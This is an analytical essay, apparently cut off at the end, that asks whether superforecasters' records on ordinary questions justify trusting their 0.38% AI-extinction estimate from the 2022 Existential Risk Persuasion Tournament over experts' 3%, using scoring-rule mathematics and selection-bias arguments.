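# Whether Good Forecasting Records Can Vouch for AI Extinction Estimates Below One Percent

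## The 2022 tournament and how forecasts are scored

In a forecasting tournament, people attach probabilities to future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Since the early 2010s, such tournaments have revealed a small group of people, called superforecasters, whose probabilities on political and economic questions stay accurate from year to year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

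Nobody can score the superforecasters' or the experts' answer for decades. The superforecasters have a scored record on other questions, whereas the experts joined the exercise because they knew the subject. Commentators disagree about how much that record should count when the two numbers conflict, and the choice can settle practical questions. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) models the benefits and harms of speeding up research when faster research also brings engineered pandemics closer, using risk figures from the same FRI exercise. The annual extinction risk Clancy derived from the experts' forecasts was 140 times the risk he derived from the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, one version of his model comes out against accelerating science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters'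 figures, the future would have to be worth far more.

### How the tournament ran

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 169 participants in all. The summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI reverses the first two figures in its text, but its table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so 80 cannot be their total.

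The 80 experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons, biology and AI. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements. The 3% figure for AI extinction is the median answer of only 29 AI experts, who were not a random sample of the AI profession. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI extinction is common. Another reader gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange conclusions. FRI itself warned that those who signed up do not represent experts in their fields. The XPT's expert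 forecasts are best read as the views of a small group with a known lean.

All participants answered the same core questions about extinction and catastrophe from various causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as spending on the largest AI training run.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters or experts and could revise their forecasts. Next, FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the mixed teams debated and revised again. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and discussion and could update once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Karger, FRI's research director, described the design in an interview published as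 *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Clancy estimates that participants typically spent dozens of hours each.

Paying people for accuracy is easy when a question resolves soon. FRI promised accuracy prizes for the questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. For the questions about 2050 and 2100, it paid participants for how well they predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts, which FRI calls intersubjective accuracy. It also gave prizes for good written rationales. The payments for the 0.38% and 3% estimates therefore did not depend on what AI actually does.

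FRI took about six months to write definitions, because "AI risk" had meant very different things in earlier estimates. A *catastrophe* in the XPT is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population. *Extinction* means either literal extinction or a fall in world population below 5,000. Several teams argued for a low estimate because this threshold is hard to meet. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand. It argued that an AI would have to hunt such people down and would have little reason to do so.

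The definition also limits comparison with other well-known figures. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 10% over roughly the next century, but he was estimating "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That could include a world where millions of people survive but can never regain control of their future, which FRI's definition excludes.

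### What the two groups answered

Hadshar gives these medians for the two AI questions:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters depends heavily on the event and the date. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but for extinction by 2100 it is about 8 times. For catastrophe, the ratio falls from 35 by 2030 to under 6 by 2100. The ratio is smallest for the larger probabilities and largest for extinction by 2030, which the superforecasters rated at one in a million.

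Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. For extinction by 2100, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less. So at least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster. Some participants entered exactly zero.

People often confuse the tournament's forecasts for all causes with its forecasts for AI alone. The median expert, across all fields, gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Even Karger, at one point in his interview, quotes the 6% and 1% as the forecasts for AI.

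Nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at about 0.5%, while superforecasters put it at 0.07%, a gap similar to the one on AI. But both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Karger takes this as evidence against a general difference in temperament or numeracy, since the groups agreed where the geological and astronomical record supplies a base rate and disagreed where no such record exists. His reading is plausible, but it rests on one question. FRI also found that participants who gave a high risk for AI tended to give high risks for biology and nuclear weapons, so a general view of how fragile the world is probably influences many of these estimates.

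Disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, had arisen by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the 23 AI experts who answered, it rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' median.

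The superforecasters thought AI risk deserved attention even at a fraction of a percent. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The tournament's organisers hoped that discussion would narrow the differences. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts would bring knowledge, the superforecasters would bring skill with probabilities, and the two groups would converge on good predictions. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. In comments under FRI's announcement, some participants pointed to the format. Discussion ran through written comment threads, feedback could take more than a week, and teammates were a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. One participant wanted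 calls to dig into the disagreements, and another thought teams of three to five people would have been more engaging. The format may well have been poor, but it probably doesn't fully explain the lack of convergence, because in a later FRI project a smaller set of participants spent 50 to 100 hours each on AI risk and still converged very little. Four months of discussion therefore did little to settle the choice between the two numbers, which is one reason people look to the forecasters' past results.

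### How a superforecaster earns the name

The label comes from a competition that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011. Several university teams competed to forecast world events most accurately. One team, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock co-founded, recruited members of the public and kept score of each person. Mellers et al. describe its winning strategy of picking the top performers each year and putting them together in elite teams. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition*, they were the top 2% of its forecasters, and the project entered them in 2012 as five teams of twelve.

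Some people finish near the top of any large contest through luck, so the average of a group selected on past scores tends to drift back towards everyone else's the next year (statisticians call this regression toward the mean). The superforecasters' average instead held up for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, which is the strongest single fact in their favour. Mellers et al. attribute the result partly to ability and cognitive style and partly to practice, motivation and the stimulation of working in good teams, and conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

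Karger's examples of the questions are who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, and whether a certain country would have protests. The questions resolved within a year or two, and for most of them a careful person could start from some history of similar cases. Karger adds that most of the evidence about how to forecast well comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

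### Calibration, the Brier score and the logarithmic score

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A person is calibrated at 20% if about one in five of the events they rated at 20% happened. Checking this takes a fair number of forecasts, because the count varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts of 20%, the expected number of events is 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so any count between 12 and 28 would be unremarkable.

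A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Tournaments therefore use scoring rules that also reward forecasters for moving towards 100% on events that happen and towards 0% on events that don't.

The *Brier score* is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happens and o = 0 if it does not:

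Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's record is the average over all questions, and lower is better. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

The *logarithmic score* uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

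Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Again 0 is perfect and lower is better, but this score has no upper limit.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true belief. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q and reports p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of the expected score with respect to p to zero gives the same condition, p = q. This incentive works only if the question resolves and somebody applies the score, so FRI had to find another incentive for 2050 and 2100.

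Here is how a forecast of 20% and a forecast of 0.38% fare under each rule:

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Event happens | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 20% | Event does not happen | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.38% | Event happens | 0.992 | 5.57 |
| 0.38% | Event does not happen | 0.000014 | 0.0038 |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, a forecast of 20% is penalized whether or not the event happens, while a forecast of 0.38% is penalized almost entirely in the rare case that it does. The two scores treat that rare case differently. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so if the event happened, a forecast of one in a million would score 0.999998, barely worse than the 0.992 for 0.38%. Under the logarithmic score, the same two forecasts would score 13.8 and 5.57. A forecast of exactly zero, which some XPT participants gave, would score 1 under the Brier score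 if the event happened and receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

### The tested range

A forecaster's *tested range* is the set of probabilities and kinds of question on which they have enough resolved forecasts to check their calibration. A person might have hundreds of resolved forecasts between 10% and 90% on elections and commodity prices, but only a handful below 2%. Their calibration can be observed where they have many resolved forecasts, but inferring that it extends to probabilities where they have few, or to other kinds of question, requires separate support. A *tail probability* is a probability close to 0, here below 1%.

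The superforecasters' 0.38% is a tail probability for an event in a technical field that could occur up to 78 years after the forecast. Their original record came mostly from questions in the middle of the probability scale that resolved within a couple of years. In a summary co-written with FRI, Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical domains such as AI, to long-range forecasts or to events unlike those in their record. Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low probabilities and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

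The AI experts had no comparable tested range in 2022, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had chosen them for their expertise. They now have a small one. In FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

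## The argument from forecasting records to the low estimate

People who prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% usually appeal to their record, but getting from a record on elections and gold prices to a number for AI extinction takes several steps. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Superforecasters have beaten other people, including subject specialists, on questions that organisers could score.
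2. Their record reflects a general skill of judgment.
3. That skill carries over to very small probabilities.
4. It also carries over to events that have no precedent and may lie decades away.
5. The AI experts have no comparable record, and the way people become AI experts may push their estimates up.

The conclusion is that the low estimate deserves more weight than the experts' 3%.

### The ranking claim and the ceiling claim

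That conclusion can mean two things. The *ranking claim* is that the superforecasters' estimate is likely to be closer to the truth than the experts'. The *ceiling claim* is that the risk is below 1%. Because the superforecasters' estimate is below 1%, a reader who accepts the ranking claim can easily treat the ceiling claim as settled too.

The ranking claim only compares two groups, so it can rest on weak premises. Even if superforecasters lose most of their advantage when a probability is tiny and the event is decades away, their estimate is still the better one to use as long as they keep a little of that advantage and the experts have nothing better to offer. The ceiling claim requires their skill to remain almost intact at fractions of a percent, for an event nobody has ever seen. Doubts about the experts don't support the ceiling claim, because 0.38% could be too low even if every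 AI expert exaggerated.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the difference. Assume that one of the two medians is correct, and let w be the probability that it is the superforecasters'. The ranking claim needs w to be above 50%. The overall risk is

w × 0.38% + (1 − w) × 3%

and this falls below 1% only when w is above about 76%. Someone who is 60% confident in the superforecasters therefore accepts the ranking claim, but should put the risk at about 1.4%.

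### What the Good Judgment Project showed

The evidence for the first two premises comes mainly from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in the IARPA competition. The competition ran in four yearly rounds from September 2011 to May 2015. In each round, forecasters received 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They chose which questions to answer and could revise their probabilities while a question was open. The project averaged each person's Brier score on a question over the days they had a forecast in place, then compared it with other people's scores on the same question, so choosing easy questions gave no advantage.

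The project had about 3,000 forecasters in its first year, judging by the five teams of twelve superforecasters chosen as the top 2%. By Tetlock's account, the project's combined forecasts beat the competition's official control group by 60% that year and 78% the next. Together with the superforecasters' steady results from year to year, this is good evidence that some people forecast such events much better than others, and that luck doesn't explain the difference.

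The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour. It taught them to start from how often similar events happen (the base rate), update in proportion to new evidence, average independent opinions and watch for common biases. The course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. This supports premise 2, because the same habits helped on questions about wars, treaties and economies. However, the project showed this only for the topics it tested, and the main habit is to look for a base rate. Premise 4 concerns whether the skill works where no base rate exists, and it needs its own evidence, as does premise 3 on small probabilities.

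### Whether superforecasters beat specialists

The control group and most of the project's forecasters were not specialists in the questions they answered. The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and blogs, and about two thirds of its later volunteers had some graduate education. Beating educated volunteers is not the same as beating people who study the subject for a living.

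The best-known evidence on specialists is the claim that the project's forecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by about 30%. But the project pooled its forecasts with its best statistical algorithm, while the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market with little trading. When the project's volunteers also traded in a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Part of the margin therefore probably came from the pooling method rather than the forecasters. The XPT's 0.38% is a plain median, so it doesn't benefit from the project's algorithm.

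It is still impressive that volunteers without secret information matched professionals who had it. But matching specialists is a weaker result than beating them, and on the resolved XPT questions, superforecasters also roughly tied with experts answering questions in their own fields. Premise 1 is strong if "others" means forecasters in general, but fairly weak if it means subject specialists.

Commentators often rely on the stronger version. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these numbers. They add that if people trust any of them, it should be the forecasters' estimates, because past research found that domain experts do worse than trained forecasters. They also think that even the forecasters' numbers may be vast overestimates.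 So they accept a conditional version of the ranking claim while denying that anyone's estimate is reliable. Their case for the ranking is only as strong as the research on domain experts.

### Clancy's three reasons

Clancy makes a fuller case for the superforecasters, whose numbers he needed for his analysis of scientific progress. His subject is engineered pandemics, not AI, and he says he lacks the expertise to judge the participants' arguments, so he relies on three indirect signs.

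The XPT participants who best predicted other people's answers, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth by this measure put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same pattern for every source of risk it asked about. Clancy reasons that people who can predict their opponents' answers plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. But someone can know what others will say without knowing who is right, and even the most accurate experts stayed above 1%.

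His second reason is that pessimism extends to topics that should be unrelated. XPT participants estimated the probability that a natural cause, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third most worried about AI gave 0.14%, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Worry about AI should have little bearing on asteroids, so Clancy infers that either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic. He thinks the experts are more likely to be too pessimistic, because people who overestimate catastrophic risks have a reason to study them and become experts, while he sees no reason why over-optimists would join forecasting tournaments and do well. Tournaments also score forecasts, which corrects general optimism, and most experts get no such correction.

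However, the asteroid figures compare worried people with unworried people, not experts with superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters also gave nearly identical medians for extinction from natural causes, which is a difficulty for his explanation. So the asteroid figures are good evidence that individual participants differ in general pessimism, but weaker evidence that this explains the gap between experts and superforecasters.

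Mild optimists might do well in tournaments because they tend to expect things to stay as they are, and questions about whether something dramatic will happen within a few months usually resolve "no". If this habit were strong enough to distort their forecasts of ordinary events, it would lower their scores. But feedback would do little to correct someone who was right about most quiet years and too dismissive of rare disasters.

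The third reason is the evidence on long-range accuracy, which Clancy calls scant. He cites a survey by Rhys (2023), in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the actual effect. He also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity specialists estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their lowest estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their highest to 5.4. Only one attack apparently happened. Clancy thinks this fits the low estimates better, and notes that the median superforecaster in the XPT roughly matched the lower end of the experts' range.

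If the attacks were independent, a true average of 2.75 would produce one attack or none about 24% of the time, so the single attack is only weak evidence against the specialists' middle estimates. It is stronger evidence against their highest estimates, since an average of 5.4 would produce so few attacks only about 3% of the time.

Clancy estimates a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts, especially about extinction. He does not do the calculation above himself, but using his figure in it gives an overall AI extinction risk of about 1.04%. Even a careful defender of the ranking claim could therefore arrive at an estimate just above the one percent ceiling.

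### Karger's refusal to choose

Karger, who helped design the XPT, would not say whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts when Luisa Rodriguez pressed him in their interview. He said the superforecasters deserve credit for their record, although it covers short-range questions. But if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, forecasting skill developed in ordinary times may not help much, and the experts deserve more weight.

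He also objected to assuming that the truth must lie between the two medians. Both could be too high if people can't tell one in a million from one in a hundred, and the experts' could be too low if the most worried experts stayed away. He advised trying a decision with both numbers and being cautious if the answer changes.

Over the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 halved, from 6% before any discussion to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This is a small sign that the experts found the superforecasters' arguments more persuasive than the superforecasters found theirs. The experts' estimate fell by more percentage points partly because it started higher. Karger warned against reading much into the change, since the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety work during those months rather than to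 the superforecasters.

### Selection in both groups

One of the two claims in Premise 5, that the experts had no comparable record in 2022, is true, and the problem extends well beyond the 29 people in the XPT. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive and concluded that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". But the missing record leaves the experts' accuracy unknown and doesn't show that their estimates are too high.

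The other claim is about selection. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people enter AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then keep reinforcing this belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might go terribly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber, where giving a high estimate of doom has become a way to signal commitment. The XPT's expert group had many ties to effective altruism, which left it open to this influence.

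Some selection effects would make the experts' estimate too low, though. Karger pointed out that the people most alarmed about AI may have skipped a forecasting exercise of about 50 hours to work on reducing the risk. He wasn't very concerned, because the XPT experts' answers were close to those in earlier expert surveys. But if those surveys also missed the most alarmed people, or attracted too many of them, the agreement is weak evidence that the XPT's experts were representative.

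The forecasters also chose to take part. Karger said that three superforecasters turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and would rather do other things, such as crosswords. If many others felt the same way, the superforecasters who joined were more worried than superforecasters in general, and 0.38% is too high to represent the whole group. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias in the wider forecasting community, which overlaps heavily with effective altruism. They argue that people worried about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

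Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A talented forecaster who becomes convinced that AI extinction is likely has a strong reason to stop answering questions about elections and work on AI safety. The remaining general forecasters would then be the less worried ones, and their median estimate would be too low.

Nobody has measured how large any of these effects are, so we don't know how far to adjust either number. The case for an upward bias is probably somewhat stronger for the experts, since many of them came from a community formed partly around concern about AI risk. But that supports only a modest preference for the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI, so only an upward bias matters for their purposes. That may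 be a fair rule for policy debates, but to judge which estimate is nearer the truth, we have to consider errors in both directions.

### Samotsvety's much higher estimates

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, another group of forecasters with good records published far higher numbers. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Eli Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere had started the group to compete on INFER, a forecasting platform. They later invited people with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. A few members were superforecasters.

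Eleven members answered. Lifland worried that the group leaned towards effective altruism, so he also gave results for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining:

| Question | All 11 members | 5 members not highly engaged in effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
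| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

For each group figure, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. (A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product.) Trimming leaves nine answers for the full group and only three for the smaller one, so the 14% is based on very few people. Still, it suggests that ties to effective altruism account for some, but not most, of the difference from the XPT.

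These figures don't measure the same event as the superforecasters' 0.38%. A takeover by AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend could leave billions of people alive, but the XPT counted only a fall in population below 5,000. The takeover question also excluded worlds in which some other catastrophe strikes before sufficiently advanced AI exists. The 38% covers any existential catastrophe from AI, including one caused by misuse.

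The AGI question allows a somewhat better comparison, because both exercises described AGI in terms of cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the XPT's superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, against Samotsvety's 38% for existential catastrophe. Different views about when AGI will arrive can't explain that gap. The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe could explain it if only about one in 38 of the catastrophes Samotsvety had in mind would amount to extinction by 2100. That is possible, but the superforecasters also gave only about 2% to AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. They seem to have expected much less harm from AI in general, not just fewer deaths after a takeover.

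### What a good record picks out

Lifland thinks Samotsvety's record is more impressive than the superforecasters'. If he is right, the argument can't be saved by saying that Samotsvety's record is weaker. When he ranked whose AI risk estimates to trust, he put Samotsvety above a superforecaster aggregate, though he admitted that he was biased. He put both below a few individuals with good judgment who had spent a very long time on the question.

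Readers challenged Lifland in the comments under *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*. He cited Samotsvety's results on INFER and two superforecaster predictions he considered poor, including one about Covid cases. A reader replied that it is easy to find a few bad calls by any strong group, and that a fair test would compare both groups on questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed that such a test would be valuable. A superforecaster agreed that superforecasters don't always try as hard as they could, but noted that Samotsvety had less diverse members and simpler methods for combining forecasts. Without a direct comparison, nobody can say which group's record is better, and it would be hard to argue that either is bad.

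Another response is that the XPT's 88 superforecasters are a better sample of good forecasters than Samotsvety's eleven friends and colleagues, some of whom joined through social connections. This is a reasonable point in favour of the ranking claim, because the XPT's median is less likely to reflect one circle's opinions and its participants spent months arguing with people who disagreed. But Samotsvety's members had their own advantage, since most had at least read or skimmed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by Joe Carlsmith, and had discussed it section by section over several weeks. About five had some expertise in AI.

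Lifland had expected his fellow forecasters to be very sceptical of the report, but almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. Either the arguments were good enough to persuade skilled judges, or the group was already inclined to find them convincing, and we can't determine which from the forecasters' scores on other questions.

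Forecasting scores measure how well a person gathers evidence, finds base rates and avoids overconfidence on questions that resolve. Two forecasters can be equally good at this and still start from very different views about whether machines smarter than people would be dangerous. Evidence soon corrects a poor starting point on most tournament questions, but there is little evidence on AI extinction that would force either forecaster to change their view, so their estimates depend largely on where they started. Carlsmith wrote that his own estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

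A good record is therefore a reason to take a forecaster's estimate seriously, but it isn't enough to pick out the superforecasters' median of 0.38% as the right one. Samotsvety's answers for takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Anyone who prefers the superforecasters' median because of their records also has to explain, using arguments about AI, why people with comparable records who gave far higher numbers were wrong.

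## What scores on ordinary questions show about very small probabilities

Suppose two forecasters give the same probabilities for every event they think is more than 5% likely, including elections, ceasefires and price movements. They differ only on events that both think very unlikely, where the first says 0.1% and the second says 0.9%. If a tournament asks them 300 questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, they will finish with identical Brier and logarithmic scores. Nobody could tell from those scores which of them is better at judging very unlikely events.

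Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the point exact. Take the odds, before seeing any outcomes, that the first forecaster's probabilities are right and the second's are wrong. To get the odds afterwards, multiply by this ratio:

(probability the first forecaster gave to what happened) ÷ (probability the second gave to what happened)

If the forecasts are identical, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The natural logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores, so that score is a convenient way to measure how much evidence a record contains.

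Adding a few questions about unlikely events barely helps to tell the two forecasters apart. Suppose the organisers add ten events that the first forecaster rates at 0.1% and the second at 0.9%, and none of them happens. The ratio rises to only 1.08, and the gap between their average Brier scores is less than three millionths.

The superforecasters' record could still count in favour of their 0.38% estimate if the habits that produce good forecasts at 20% also produce good forecasts at 0.2%. That is premise 3 of the argument, and only evidence from forecasts at low probabilities can support it.

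### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even an enormous record would not expose a forecaster who overstates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports an event's true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% when the true probability is lower, such as 0.2%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%.

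F is the better forecaster by construction. Yet according to Narayanan and Kapoor, F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of finishing with the better average under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

To see where these numbers come from, write p for the true probability of an event and ε for G's floor, here 0.01. F and G differ only when p is below ε. On such a question, G's expected logarithmic score is worse than F's by

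p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

For small probabilities this is close to ε − p − p ln(ε/p), which averages ε/4, or 0.0025, over all p between 0 and ε. Only a fraction ε of all questions lies in that range, so the average gap over the whole set is ε²/4, or 0.000025. Under the Brier score, the expected gap on a single question is (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3 below the floor and ε³/3, or about 0.0000003, over the whole set.

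F's and G's scores also vary a lot from question to question, because an event that had a 30% chance either happens or doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor take the variance of a single score to be about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). N has to be large enough to make that much smaller than the gap. The required N grows with one over the square of the gap, so it is of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, that is on the order of a hundred million questions for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score.

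Their figures are rough because they drop the constant factors. When the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact variances are 0.25 for the logarithmic score and about 0.039 for the Brier score. Keeping the constants gives about two billion questions for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score. On its own assumptions, the thought experiment therefore supports its inventors' point even more strongly than they claimed.

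### The same experiment with shared questions

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions is that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". F might therefore get an unlucky batch in which several unlikely things happen, while G gets an easy one. Almost all of the hundred million questions are needed to average out that kind of luck, which has nothing to do with how F and G treat small probabilities.

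Tournaments, including the Good Judgment Project, normally compare people on the same questions. If F and G answer the same questions, they give the same forecast on 99 out of 100 and get the same score on those, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. The calculation below makes this change and keeps the rest of the thought experiment the same. It isn't in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, so every step is shown.

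Let d be G's logarithmic score minus F's on one question, so a positive d means F did better. When p is at least ε, d is zero. When p is below ε, d is about ε − p if the event doesn't happen, which is a tiny gain for F. If the event does happen, d is −ln(ε/p), a larger loss for F, because G gave the event a higher probability.

The average of d over all questions is still ε²/4. Its variance comes almost entirely from the rare questions on which the event happens. Averaging p × (ln(ε/p))² over p between 0 and ε gives ε/4, and multiplying by the share of questions below the floor gives ε²/4. The quiet questions add a term of order ε³, small enough to ignore. For F to have a 95% chance of leading, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so

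N = 1.645² × (variance of d) ÷ (average of d)² = 2.71 × 4/ε² ≈ 11/ε²

If ε is 0.01, N is about 108,000 questions, about 1,080 of which have true probabilities below 1%. Under the Brier score, the same steps give a variance of ε⁴/3 and an average of ε³/3, so N is about 8/ε², or 81,000.

| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F leads G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 1/ε⁴, or 100 million | about 1/ε⁶, or 1 trillion |
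| F and G answer the same questions | about 11/ε², or 108,000 | about 8/ε², or 81,000 |
| Of the shared questions, those below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

The formula assumes F's total lead follows a bell curve, which slightly overstates F's chance of leading because the result depends on five or six events. For the logarithmic score, a more exact calculation gives F about a 93% chance of leading after 1,080 low-probability questions and a 95% chance after about 1,400.

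So it is possible in principle to detect when a forecaster overstates tail risks. The other 107,000 questions contribute nothing to the comparison between F and G, so an organiser could ask only about events below 1%. Asking a thousand or so independent questions of that kind would be a big project, but not an unreasonable one.

But Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the existing records. The Good Judgment Project's main data set covers 380 questions. If their true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about four would fall below 1%, and the expected evidence from the entire tournament would favor F over G by odds of about 1.01 to 1. The actual number below 1% may have been lower, because IARPA considered events with probabilities below 10% or above 90% too easy and chose questions nearer the middle.

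The scoring added to the problem. The project ranked people by Brier score when it picked its superforecasters, and under that rule a person who says 0% for events that happen 1% of the time scores, on average, only 0.0001 worse per question than a person who says 1%. Someone could therefore be picked as a superforecaster despite being very bad at estimating probabilities below 1%.

### Testing 0.38% against 3%

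F and G are hard to tell apart partly because G is never far wrong. The XPT's two medians differ by a factor of eight, and a gap that large is easier to test.

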